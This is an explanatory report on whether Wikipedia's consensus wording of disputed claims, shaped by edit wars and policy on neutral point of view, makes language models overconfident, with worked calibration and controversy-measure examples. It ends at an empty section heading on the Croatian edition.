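# How Wikipedia's consensus wording of contested claims affects language models' confidence

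## What is encyclopedia framing, and what does it mean for a model to be calibrated?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and revise in more than 300 languages. Readers open its articles over 15 billion times a month, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site. Wikipedia's text also reaches people who never visit the site, because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of text that include it. An article has only one current text, so editors who disagree about a claim must eventually accept one wording. A model that learns from that wording might sound more certain than the evidence justifies, or might leave minority views out of its answers.

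Take the question of who composed the *Iliad*. An encyclopedia could put the same claim to its readers in three ways:

- The classicist Martin West argued that a single poet composed the *Iliad*.
- Classicists disagree about whether a single poet composed the *Iliad* or whether it took shape over generations of oral performance.
- A single poet composed the *Iliad*.

A reader of the first version learns that one scholar held the view, but almost nothing about how many others do. The second marks the matter as open, but a reader can't tell from it whether classicists split evenly or nine to one. The third expresses no doubt, so a reader who knows nothing about Homer would reasonably treat the claim as close to certain. Wikipedia's editors call this last form a statement in Wikipedia's own voice, meaning that the article asserts the claim as fact without naming anyone who holds it. *Encyclopedia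 framing* is the use of this impersonal voice to present a disputed matter as settled knowledge.

Stating a claim in Wikipedia's own voice is often the right choice, and attributing it to someone can mislead just as badly. Johnson and colleagues give "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" as an example of a fact presented as an opinion. The right wording depends on how much informed people disagree, and Wikipedia has rules for judging that.

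### What editors may write

Neutral point of view is one of the English Wikipedia's three core content policies. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), an article in the site's community newspaper, dates it to February 2001, which makes it the site's first policy. Editors have since changed how they apply it. The policy requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias", and they cannot set it aside by consensus. In June 2026, a working group that included Risker proposed a common standard for all language editions. Its draft places neutrality above editor consensus and every other policy.

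The other two policies concern evidence. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may not add a claim, even one they are sure is true, until a reliable source has published it. Under its no original research policy, they also may not combine published material to reach a conclusion that the sources do not state. Someone who notices that five papers, read together, refute a popular theory has to wait for a reliable source to publish that observation. An article therefore reports what reputable publications have said, a standard that an older version of the verifiability policy described as "verifiability, not truth". If the published literature is overconfident about a claim, an article that reports it faithfully will be overconfident too.

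Wikipedia's rule of *due weight* gives each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the general public. In 2003 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested as a rule of thumb that editors should easily be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. He added that the view of an extremely small minority does not belong on the site, even if it is true, except perhaps in a side article. An article can therefore follow the rules and still omit something that millions of people believe. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight as important as neutral tone and "often much harder to assess", since a critic must first establish the balance of reliable sources.

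As written, these rules forbid encyclopedia framing of a live dispute. Editors are supposed to describe the controversy without resolving it or retreating to a middle position. When sources disagree, the verifiability policy offers the pattern "John Smith argues X, while Paul Jones maintains Y". Editors must still decide whether a dispute is live, which is the hard part.

Editors fought over this in November 2025. The English article "Gaza genocide" described, in Wikipedia's own voice, Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) quotes Wales's objection that the claim is "highly contested". Wilmot's *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (2026) recounts that Wales wanted the article to report that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions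 as genocide. This infuriated editors who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence, and one told Wales to "Show your homework and argue your position". Both sides could appeal to neutrality. Wales thought the article asserted one side of a dispute, while a defender could reply that treating a well-supported finding and its denials as equals gives the denials more weight than the evidence supports.

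Editors settle such arguments by *consensus*, which under Wikipedia's policy requires neither unanimity nor a vote. An edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes it or reverts it, which restores an earlier version of the page. If discussion follows, the quality of the arguments is supposed to matter more than the number of people making them. If the discussion ends without agreement, the earlier version usually stays. Administrators can block editors who misbehave, but they do not rule on content.

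A sentence may therefore stand because its defenders argued better, because nobody objected, or because the objectors could not agree on a replacement. A reader cannot tell which from the article. Some editors also doubt the official account. In a comment under Risker's article, the user ToBeFree wrote that consensus-building "often ends up as a vote". Either way, the wording reflects agreement among the editors who took part, which is only indirect evidence of agreement among experts.

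### How a model learns from text

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model. The model works through a very large corpus and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its numerical weights, to reduce the error in these predictions (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 99% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces what developers call a base model. The penalty does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or sentences that survived a long argument from sentences that nobody checked. Developers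 influence the result mainly by choosing the text. For GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, they mixed filtered web pages with curated collections.

A base model continues text, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers first train it on example answers. Then, in the most common method, people rank several of its answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. For mathematics and code, developers can instead reward answers that a program has checked. Post-training can take far less computation than pretraining. For InstructGPT, the model with which OpenAI introduced much of this method, Türkoğlu reports about 65 units of computation for post-training at the largest size, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Yet the people judging the answers preferred an InstructGPT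 model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. There were only about 40 judges, most of them English speakers. Because a little training of this kind changes a model's manner a great deal, a chatbot's confident tone could come from the encyclopedia text in its training data or from the people who judged its answers.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence can mean two things. *Internal confidence* is the probability the model assigns to an answer. If the question is whether a single poet composed the *Iliad*, a researcher can look at the probability of the token "yes", or ask the question a hundred times and count how often the model answers "yes". *Expressed confidence* is how certain the model's answer sounds to the user, whether it gives a number ("95% sure") or uses words ("it is well established that"). Hedges such as "may" or "some researchers think" lower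 expressed confidence.

A model's stated confidence may not match how often it is correct. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this is because a stated confidence is just more generated text. Training teaches a model how people say they are sure, but not how often those people turn out to be correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experimental evidence of the mismatch. It identified one direction of internal activity in several models that tracks whether an answer is correct, and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (a value of 1 would mean the same direction). Steering the stated confidence towards the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, which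 suggests that the models had usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and correctness. In the definition of Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, outcomes to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 70% should happen roughly 70% of the time. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers:

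ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions. On 50 it states 90% confidence and gets 35 right, which is 70%. On the other 50 it states 60% confidence and gets 30 right, which is 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.1, and all of it comes from the answers given at 90% confidence.

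Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a low calibration error is not enough. The model in the example is right 65% of the time overall. If it stated 65% for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The overconfident model scores 0.245, and the model that always states 65% scores 0.2275. A model that stated 70% and 60% where those figures matched its accuracy would score 0.225.

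Real models look more like the overconfident one. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems and found that stated confidence clustered at a few high values, with fewer than 5% of responses below one half. Confidence in wrong answers clustered the same way. Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models by Brier score, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

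All of these measurements require known correct answers. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the *Iliad*, and defining calibration for such questions is a separate problem.

### Three kinds of contested claim

A *contested claim* is one on which informed people disagree, whether about evidence or values. Firm wording affects some contested claims differently from others, so grouping them together would make the evidence about models impossible to interpret.

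On some questions, a strong majority of experts disagrees with a fringe. For example, a few writers maintain that somebody other than Shakespeare wrote the plays, but nearly all scholars of the period reject the idea. Wikipedia can accurately state in its own voice that Shakespeare wrote them, and a model that says flatly that he wrote *Hamlet* is well calibrated. A more likely error than overconfidence is false balance, which makes the fringe look bigger than it is.

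Specialists are divided on the *Iliad*, so a model that gives one answer at 95% confidence goes beyond what they know. Even if that answer later proves correct, the model still misleads users about how far experts agree.

Other disputes are about values. Whether the British Museum should return the Parthenon sculptures to Greece depends partly on what happened when Lord Elgin's agents removed them, but people who accept the same history still disagree. No experiment or document could show that a model was right 80% of the time about such questions, so calibration in the ordinary sense does not apply. One can instead measure *viewpoint coverage*, the share of the distinct views people hold that an answer represents. In these disputes, a *minority view* is one that a smaller part of the public holds, rather than one that few experts hold.

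Many disputes fall into more than one of these categories. The argument over the Gaza article involved evidence, the legal definition of genocide and moral judgment, and the editors were divided partly over which kind of dispute they were having.

### The chain from edit war to answer

The suspicion about Wikipedia and language models consists of four claims. First, disputes among editors, including *edit wars* in which they repeatedly undo each other's changes, end in firmly worded text. Second, that text carries extra weight in training. Third, models learn its confidence as well as its content. Fourth, their answers then overstate how far people agree, or omit minority views.

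Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time, and each could fail while the others hold. The text that remains after a dispute dies down may keep its attributions and hedges, as Wikipedia's policies require, in which case giving Wikipedia extra weight in training would make models more cautious. Or the text may be firm but have little effect on models, because news reports, books and forum posts about a famous dispute can far outnumber the copies of one article.

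Even if Wikipedia's wording is firm and influential, a model could learn from it *that* a single poet composed the *Iliad* but learn how certain to be from other sources. The near-perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence make this plausible, though that experiment did not test disputed claims. Post-training may also mask what the base model learned, because developers can reward answers that present several positions, or answers that express a certainty the model did not learn from an encyclopedia.

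The models that Wang and colleagues tested were also overconfident in their answers to mathematics problems, where disputes on Wikipedia cannot be the cause. A chatbot that sounds too certain about the *Iliad* may therefore sound too certain about everything. To show that encyclopedia framing contributes, a study would have to find that overconfidence is greater where Wikipedia's wording is firmer, or that it changes when the wording changes.

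## How do Wikipedia's edit wars end, and what does the settled text leave out?

If disputes among editors make Wikipedia's wording too firm, that must happen between the first disagreement and the *settled text*, the version that remains once the dispute has died down. Researchers have studied the disputes in great detail because Wikipedia records every edit, but they have paid much less attention to the wording of the settled text.

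### From a changed sentence to arbitration

Suppose the article on the *Iliad* describes its authorship as disputed, and an editor changes this to state as fact that a single poet composed it. A second editor reverts the change. Wikipedia's Short BRD page, an advice essay on the "bold, revert, discuss" cycle, compares a revert to a stop sign. It advises that both editors should now discuss the change on the article's talk page and leave the earlier wording in place while they do.

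If the first editor restores the flat statement instead, and the second removes it again, they have an edit war. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, being right is no defence. Administrators will usually block an editor who makes more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, typically for a day on a first offence. They can also act against someone who stays under the limit, and on contentious topics they may lower the limit to one revert. Reverts that remove obvious vandalism or badly sourced contentious claims about living people don't count.

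Because the limit applies to each person, it favours the side with more people. One editor facing three opponents can make three reverts a day, while the opponents can make nine between them, although administrators may still treat a coordinated run of reverts as edit warring. The policy also advises editors to leave a necessary revert to somebody else, since a second person's revert "would then demonstrate consensus".

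When editors can't agree on the talk page, Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy gives them several ways to bring in outsiders. Two editors can ask for a third opinion. Editors can also post at a noticeboard, such as the ones for neutrality and for fringe theories, ask a volunteer to moderate, or open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to weigh in. Taking part is voluntary. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, whose decisions are binding and can include a total ban from the site. It does not take disputes about content.

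When editors can't agree, the earlier version usually stays, whether it is firm or hedged. In this example the cautious sentence survives, but if the flat statement had been there first, the editor who wanted to mention the disagreement would have had to persuade the others. Wikipedia's consensus policy makes exceptions for contentious material about living people, which usually comes out if editors can't agree on it, and for disputed external links, which stay out until they do. Editors who reopen a question also take some risk, because others may regard a challenge to a recent consensus as disruptive.

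Some disputes end with more cautious text. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) recounts a fight over gun control that Kane and Fichman documented in 2009. Neither camp persuaded the other, and they settled on wording that expressed each point of view. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argues that consensus originally meant "a frank admission that there were multiple, competing views". He complains that editors now often declare a completely one-sided article to be the consensus. Neither this one example nor Sanger's complaint shows how common such compromises are.

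### Measuring an edit war

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, devised a way to find edit wars without reading the articles. Their program computes a short fingerprint of each version's full text. When a later version has the same fingerprint as an earlier one, somebody has reverted the changes in between. Many reverts only remove vandalism, so the program looks for *mutual reverts*, in which each of two editors has reverted the other. It weights each such pair by the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article, since vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits. It then leaves out the pair with the highest weight, in case the conflict is a feud between two people, and multiplies the total by the number of editors involved in mutual reverts:

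M = E × Σ min(N_d, N_r)

Here E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts. N_d and N_r are the numbers of edits the reverted and reverting editors have made to the article. The sum covers every mutually reverting pair except the top one.

Suppose Ana has made 60 edits to the *Iliad* article and has exchanged reverts with Ben (40 edits), Carla (15) and Dev (5). The smaller counts in the three pairs are 40, 15 and 5. Leaving out the pair of Ana and Ben gives 15 + 5 = 20, and multiplying by E, the four editors, gives M = 80. That is far below 1,000, the researchers' threshold for calling an article controversial. The definition of E varies between papers. *Value production in a collaborative environment* (Yasseri and Kertész, 2012) defines it as all editors involved in the article, so six peaceful contributors would raise M from 80 to 200.

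Yasseri and colleagues applied the measure to the English Wikipedia as of January 2010. They started with 3.2 million articles and discarded those with under 1,000 characters or under 100 edits, leaving about 223,000. About 84,000 of these had an M above zero, about 12,000 exceeded 1,000, and fewer than 100 exceeded a million. Serious edit wars had therefore affected fewer than one in 250 of the original 3.2 million articles.

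*Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) lists the most disputed Wikipedia articles up to March 2010. The top three in English were "George W. Bush", "Anarchism" and "Muhammad", followed by a list of a professional wrestling company's personnel and "Global warming". In Spanish, several football clubs made the top ten. A high controversy score (M) shows that editors fought over an article, but not that they fought over the kind of contested claim that matters for calibration.

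The method also misses some edit wars. Under Wikipedia's policy, undoing part of another editor's change counts as a revert, but the fingerprints match only if the whole text is identical to an earlier version. An editor who deletes "probably" and corrects a comma elsewhere produces no match. Small disputes over hedges, the ones most relevant to encyclopedia framing, may therefore go mostly undetected.

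### How the fighting stops

M almost never falls, so periods when it grows mark edit wars. Yasseri and colleagues traced M edit by edit for articles where it exceeded 1,000 and found three patterns. Some articles had a single war that built up, peaked and died away, such as the one on the Muhammad cartoons published by the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*. Others, such as "Iran", had repeated wars separated by periods of peace. In a sample of 44 articles about stable, factual subjects, a new war came on average 1,300 edits after the last. A third group, including "Anarchism" and "Barack Obama", had wars that never stopped.

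The researchers charted how common each pattern was at each level of M but gave no overall percentages. Only a small fraction of the articles had repeated wars. Most had either a single war or an endless one. Endless wars became more common as M rose, and above a million they were the only kind. According to Yasseri and Kertész, most disputed articles reach consensus, and the endless wars number a few hundred at most.

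"Consensus" here means only that M has stopped rising, which would happen whether one side had persuaded the other, given up or left the site. After reading the talk pages, Yasseri and colleagues concluded that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit". Most ended because of outside intervention, exhaustion or one group clearly outnumbering the other. This conclusion was an impression rather than a count, and it is more than a decade old, but it seems to conflict with Wikipedia's official principle that the better argument should prevail.

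Bans remove some participants. Iñiguez and colleagues found that 17% of English Wikipedia editors with more than 1,000 edits had been banned at some point, compared with 9% of those with more than one edit. They take this as a sign of involvement in edit wars, though Wikipedia also bans editors for vandalism and other offences.

Some of the endless wars may have had truces that M doesn't show. Gandica, Sampaio dos Aidos and Carvalho (2018), in *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia*, noticed that M keeps rising after a conflict ends if the former opponents continue to edit peacefully, because it depends on their edit counts. They proposed counting the reverts between each pair of editors instead. The two measures share 80 of their top 100 articles, but in part of the history of "Anarchism", the new measure stayed flat during several periods when M rose.

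Very few people do most of the fighting. In many articles, and for long periods, the five pairs of editors who reverted each other most accounted for more than half of M. Their share fell below half only in controversial articles with more than 10,000 edits, where new editors kept replacing the old ones in the dispute. Five pairs are at most ten people, so an article on a question that divides an entire academic field may owe its wording to the persistence of very few editors.

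### Simulated editors

This kind of agreement can arise even without evidence to agree about. In the simulation by Iñiguez and colleagues, each editor holds an opinion between 0 and 1, and the article has a position on the same scale. For the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both South Korea and Japan claim, 0 would stand for full support for one country and 1 for the other. When two editors meet, they move towards each other if their opinions are already close, and otherwise ignore each other. An editor who finds the article close to their own opinion moves towards it, while one who finds it too far away moves the article towards their own opinion. For example, an editor at 0.9 who shifts an article at 0.5 by a fifth of the distance moves it to 0.58.

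In simulations, a fixed group of editors always reaches agreement eventually. When each edit changes the article only slightly, the article stays near the middle, but agreement can take an extremely long time. With medium-sized edits, the article swings between the camps and then settles quickly, usually nearer one of the extremes, even though the editors' opinions were evenly spread at the start. With large edits, the extremists soon move to the middle.

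The simulation reproduced all three patterns from the real data when the researchers replaced departing editors with new ones whose opinions were random. In one set of runs, raising the chance of replacement at each step from 0.1% to 0.3% turned a mostly peaceful article into one with almost constant conflict. Turnover may also affect the wording of real articles. Sverrir Steinsson, who studied how Wikipedia came to describe fringe ideas more firmly, says the departure of editors played a large role in that change.

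The simulation contains no sources, experts or facts, so a stable article need not mean that anyone has resolved the question. It is weaker as an account of the real site, because the researchers tuned its settings to match particular articles. It also can't test whether disputes produce firmer text, because it represents an article's position as a single number for the side it favours and doesn't distinguish "a single poet composed the *Iliad*" from "a single poet probably composed the *Iliad*".

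### Do opponents write better articles together?

If so few people settle a dispute, it matters who they are. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined whether politically mixed groups write better articles in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. The scores were rough, with a correlation of 0.35 between score and party among 28 editors who reported their party in a survey. A group's polarization was the variance of its members' scores, which is 0 if all the scores are the same and 1 if the members divide evenly between the two extremes. An algorithm graded the quality of about 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science, from "stub" to "featured article".

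Mixed groups did better, even after the researchers controlled for article length, the numbers of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57 for politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. (Their table has slightly different figures, 18.88 for politics and 1.79 for science.) But one unit is the entire distance from perfect uniformity to perfect division, and the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. Taking the estimate for politics at face value, a rise of 0.04 would improve the odds by about 12%.

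Discussions on the talk pages may explain how this works. The most polarized third of groups discussed a range of subjects about 6% narrower than the least polarized third did, but used a vocabulary 23% more diverse. They also argued at greater length, cited Wikipedia's policies more often and had fewer toxic outbursts. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also counts political division among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength, on the grounds that long arguments lead to articles that present several points of view. If that is right, conflict often makes articles more open about disagreement, contrary to the suspicion about edit wars.

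But Shi and colleagues measured quality, and a thorough, well-organised article can still state a disputed claim as fact. Good articles may also attract a wider range of editors, so the direction of cause is uncertain.

Greenstein and Zhu came closer to measuring neutrality. They paired 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same subjects, collected on 8 June 2012. They estimated each article's slant by looking for phrases that either Democrats or Republicans tend to use. Quartz's *Wikipedia’s not as biased as you might think* gives "civil rights" and "trade deficit" as Democratic examples and "illegal immigration" and "border security" as Republican ones. They defined bias as the size of the slant in either direction. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more biased overall, but the gap narrowed with more revisions.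 Quartz reports that it had disappeared in the most heavily revised quarter of articles. Wikipedia's articles also tend to be longer, and bias per word was nearly the same in both encyclopedias.

The study compared different articles at one moment and did not follow the same ones over time, so we can't conclude from it that revision reduces slant. *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*, one of the site's own articles, describes an earlier study from 2012 that suggested individual articles had changed little, and newer ones with the opposite slant had balanced the collection as a whole. A neutral score also doesn't mean the wording is cautious. An article can score zero by presenting both parties' arguments in their own terms, or by avoiding their favourite phrases while asserting one side's conclusion.

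### What a copy of the article loses

Someone reading Wikipedia on the site can open an article's history or talk page to see what editors fought about, but someone with a copy of the text often can't. As Yasseri and Kertész explain, Wikipedia offers some downloads with the full history of every article and others with only the latest versions. By their count, the English site had 28 million pages in 2012, including 4.1 million articles and 4.2 million article talk pages.

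Suppose the flat statement about the *Iliad* wins. A copy of the latest version contains that sentence but not the earlier reverts, the objections on the talk page, or any sign of how many editors objected. It also doesn't show how long the sentence has stood. Ten years without a challenge would be some evidence that informed readers accept it, but in an endless edit war the copy contains whatever the last editor saved. Two copies made a day apart could give opposite answers, both stated without qualification.

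The discarded edit histories and talk pages would be useful for judging how confident to be in a claim. The controversy measure M can be calculated without understanding the text. Talk page length is also informative, and in the English Wikipedia it had a correlation of 0.54 with M. It works less well in other languages. Hungarian editors, for example, tend to fight in the article itself and say little on the talk page. DYNAMICQA, a set of test questions for language models, uses reverts to identify disputed facts. Without the history, a reader can see signs of a dispute only if editors have written them into the article, such as a hedge or the name of a dissenting scholar. Attribution is therefore more important for a model trained on copies of the articles than for a person who can look up the argument.

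### Settled articles that disagree

Editors reach agreement one page at a time, and the resulting pages sometimes contradict each other. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages that contradict a given statement. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English edition of November 2024. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them (3.3% of the sample) conflicted with something else on the site. The margin of error runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, and the true rate is probably higher because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. Across the whole encyclopedia, that range would mean between 38 and 122 million inconsistent facts.

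Wikipedia's article on the French title of Duke of Châtellerault, for example, states two conflicting dates as fact. A table dates the title's creation to 1492, while the text says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received it in 1515. He was born in 1492, so somebody probably mistook his birth year for the year the title was created.

Semnani and colleagues assembled WIKICOLLIDE, a set of 955 facts checked by people, of which 331 were inconsistent. Numbers accounted for 55% of the inconsistencies, and many of those were off by only one. About 11% came from different definitions of the same term, which is closer to a real dispute. The researchers treated legitimate differences between scholars as false alarms, so their figures don't show how often Wikipedia's articles take opposite sides on a contested claim. The figures do show that Wikipedia states dates with the same impersonal confidence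 whether or not anyone has checked them against other articles.

The contradictions also affect tests of language models, because many take their correct answers from Wikipedia. In AmbigQA, a set of questions designed to have unambiguous answers, 4.0% of the answers conflicted with another passage on Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for automated fact-checking, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported did. A model could lose marks for overconfidence by giving an answer that another Wikipedia article states as fact.

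## How did Wikipedia come to state disputed claims more firmly?

Homeopathy is a form of alternative medicine whose practitioners treat illness with extremely diluted substances. In 2001, Wikipedia's new article on it opened by calling it a "controversial system of alternative medicine". By 2015, the opening flatly called it a pseudoscience. The wording changed mainly because editors changed their idea of what a neutral encyclopedia may say. New evidence explains little of the change, since the medical review that the article came to quote, which dismissed homeopathy as "placebo therapy at best and quackery at worst", dates from 1998, before Wikipedia existed.

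Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, traced this shift in the openings of 63 English Wikipedia articles from January 2001 to June 2020. The articles cover subjects, from health and climate to religion and history, that public debate has linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories, extremism or other fringe ideas. He chose the openings because they are the most read and most disputed part of an article. He took a stable version from the end of each year, or more often where the text kept changing, and placed each version in one of five categories. Skepchick's *Study*, a blog post about the research, gives the wording of the homeopathy article at each stage.

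| Category | How the opening treats the fringe view | The homeopathy article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fringe normalization | Presents it as legitimate, without criticism | (never in this category) |
| 2. Teach the controversy | Presents it as one side of an active dispute | 2001: "controversial system of alternative medicine" |
| 3. False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise and evidence ("some scientists say"), but gives supporters room to rebut them | 2006: "lack of convincing scientific evidence" |
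| 4. Identification of the fringe view | Makes clear that the critics far outnumber the supporters, who still get some space | 2013: "the scientific community regards homeopathy as a sham" |
| 5. Proactive fringe-busting | States the critics' position as fact in Wikipedia's own voice and gives supporters no space | 2015: "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" |

None of the 63 articles moved towards legitimising a fringe view. Older articles tended to start out lenient and become firmer, while newer ones tended to be firm from the start. Steinsson writes that in the early years, a typical article on a subject like homeopathy took the form "Some say X, others say Y", even when scientists overwhelmingly said X.

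The categories record how an article treats a fringe idea, which isn't quite the same as how firmly editors have worded it. An opening that stated as fact that homeopathic remedies cure asthma would fall into category 1. Rewriting it as a dispute between homeopaths and their critics would move it up to category 2 but make it less firm. From category 2 upwards, each step makes the text firmer, but the last step also removes information. Readers of the 2013 wording learn who rejects homeopathy and roughly how widely, but the 2015 wording gives only the conclusion, so readers have to assume, correctly in this case, that experts agree on it.

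### How the losing side left

Steinsson first points to the vagueness of Wikipedia's neutrality rule. Early editors took it to mean that they should describe a controversy without taking part in it, and they accepted weak sources as long as the text attributed the claims. But the rule had no instructions for applying it to particular subjects, and two camps formed. On the homeopathy article, the camp Steinsson calls pro-fringe questioned the use of *New York Times* reporting and wanted sceptical studies presented as opinions, with room for rebuttals from homeopathic organisations. The anti-fringe camp wanted the sceptical findings stated in Wikipedia's own voice and strongly opposed material sourced to those organisations.

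The anti-fringe camp won some important early disputes. The Arbitration Committee officially judges only conduct, but its rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 supported some of that camp's views, and it mainly sanctioned prolific editors from the other side. A fairly small group of experienced editors also drafted guidelines to supplement the neutrality rule, covering reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008). Many of these editors were arguing over the same issues on individual articles at the time.

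Each victory made the next one easier. Editors who stayed learned the rules and were more likely to become administrators, a post that generally requires the support of 75% of those voting. The losing side had fewer people to share its reverts, so its members were more likely to break the limit on edit warring. Some kept fighting and were banned, others left or edited less, and the rest adapted. An editor who had once wanted every claim attributed might now insist that Wikipedia state a *New York Times* criticism of a left-wing politician as fact, which would help entrench the new interpretation.

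To check whether this happened beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson sampled contested votes on how to apply the neutrality rule to fringe topics and checked what later happened to the voters. Those who had voted for the more lenient reading left at a higher rate. He argues that the loss was greater than the difference in rates, because many of the lenient voters who left had been prolific editors, while many of the anti-fringe voters who left had not. One lenient voter, who had made about 65,000 edits before cutting back sharply, complained of liberal bias, unequal treatment by administrators and the "headcount" of editors at contested articles.

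The editors who remained also ranked the sources. In 2017, they voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, for statements of fact, and over the next four years they did the same to 38 more sources. Earlier attempts to prohibit such sources had failed, and Steinsson attributes the change to the departure of the editors who had blocked them. Johnson and colleagues stress that Wikipedia has no list of sources that editors may never use, so "ban" is slightly too strong a word for these decisions. But they also report that once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time it stays in an article falls to a third.

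Once editors rank sources by reliability, Wikipedia can state a disputed view as fact even if nobody has changed their mind about it. Suppose the *New York Times* calls a claim a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees. Under the old approach, an article would attribute one view to each newspaper. Editors have since judged the *Post* unreliable, so its dissent no longer counts, and the article can call the claim a conspiracy theory in Wikipedia's own voice. This may be the right result if the *Post* is wrong, but readers can infer from the firm wording only that the sources editors trust agree with each other.

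### Other explanations for the change

Steinsson argues against the idea that outside events changed editors' minds. Donald Trump's election, the Brexit referendum and the spread of fake news sites all came around 2016, shortly before the vote on the *Daily Mail*, but he says the wording had been changing gradually for years by then and editors had argued about the reliability of sources for nearly a decade. He also considers a slower version, in which editors' attitudes drifted along with society's. Some editors did change their views, but many members of both camps voted the same way for years. He argues that the losing side could have blocked the drastic changes if more of them had stayed, because consensus on Wikipedia usually takes about two-thirds of the votes.

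Steinsson doubts that Wikipedia's wording became firmer just because its sources changed, since news coverage and research did not all move in one direction across subjects as different as those in his sample. On climate change, opponents of the mainstream view moved from denying any warming to disputing how much of it humans cause, but Wikipedia's editors left out or debunked the newer arguments too. Steinsson also doubts that better-informed newcomers caused the change, because new editors must learn the existing rules or leave, and many of the earliest editors on pseudoscience articles said they were scientists or had advanced degrees.

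These replies make a sudden outside shock unlikely, but they don't show that editors had to leave for the text to become firmer. Stricter rules on sources might have had the same effect even if everyone had stayed. Johnson and colleagues report that the number of sentences without citations on the English Wikipedia has fallen steadily over the past ten years, so editors now have more support for stating things plainly. The new rules, the departures and the better citations all came in the same period, and Steinsson's close reading of the archives can't easily separate their effects.

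The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, raises two further problems. First, Steinsson published a 110-page supplement showing how he classified the articles, but not how he classified individual editors, so other researchers can't check whom he counted as pro-fringe. Second, he defined the camps partly by politics. The pro-fringe camp consists of editors "more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism", while their opponents are liberal as well as anti-pseudoscience. An editor who wanted to cite more conservative newspapers could therefore be grouped with one who believed in homeopathy. Steinsson's explanation for why the wording changed depends on these labels, though his finding that it changed does not.

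The Signpost also contrasts Steinsson's result with Greenstein and Zhu's earlier finding that Wikipedia's coverage of US politics had moved from left to right. The two results are compatible, because an article can use fewer of the Democratic phrases that Greenstein and Zhu counted while becoming harsher about conspiracy theories.

The choice of articles limits how far the study's findings apply to contested claims in general. On nearly all of the scientific topics, most experts are on one side, so firmer wording probably made those articles more accurate. The sample may also exclude ideas that people once dismissed and later took seriously, since these no longer look like fringe topics. It contains few, if any, disputes that divide specialists, like the one over the *Iliad*. Editors might have become firmer about those too, but Steinsson didn't test this.

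### The Croatian edition

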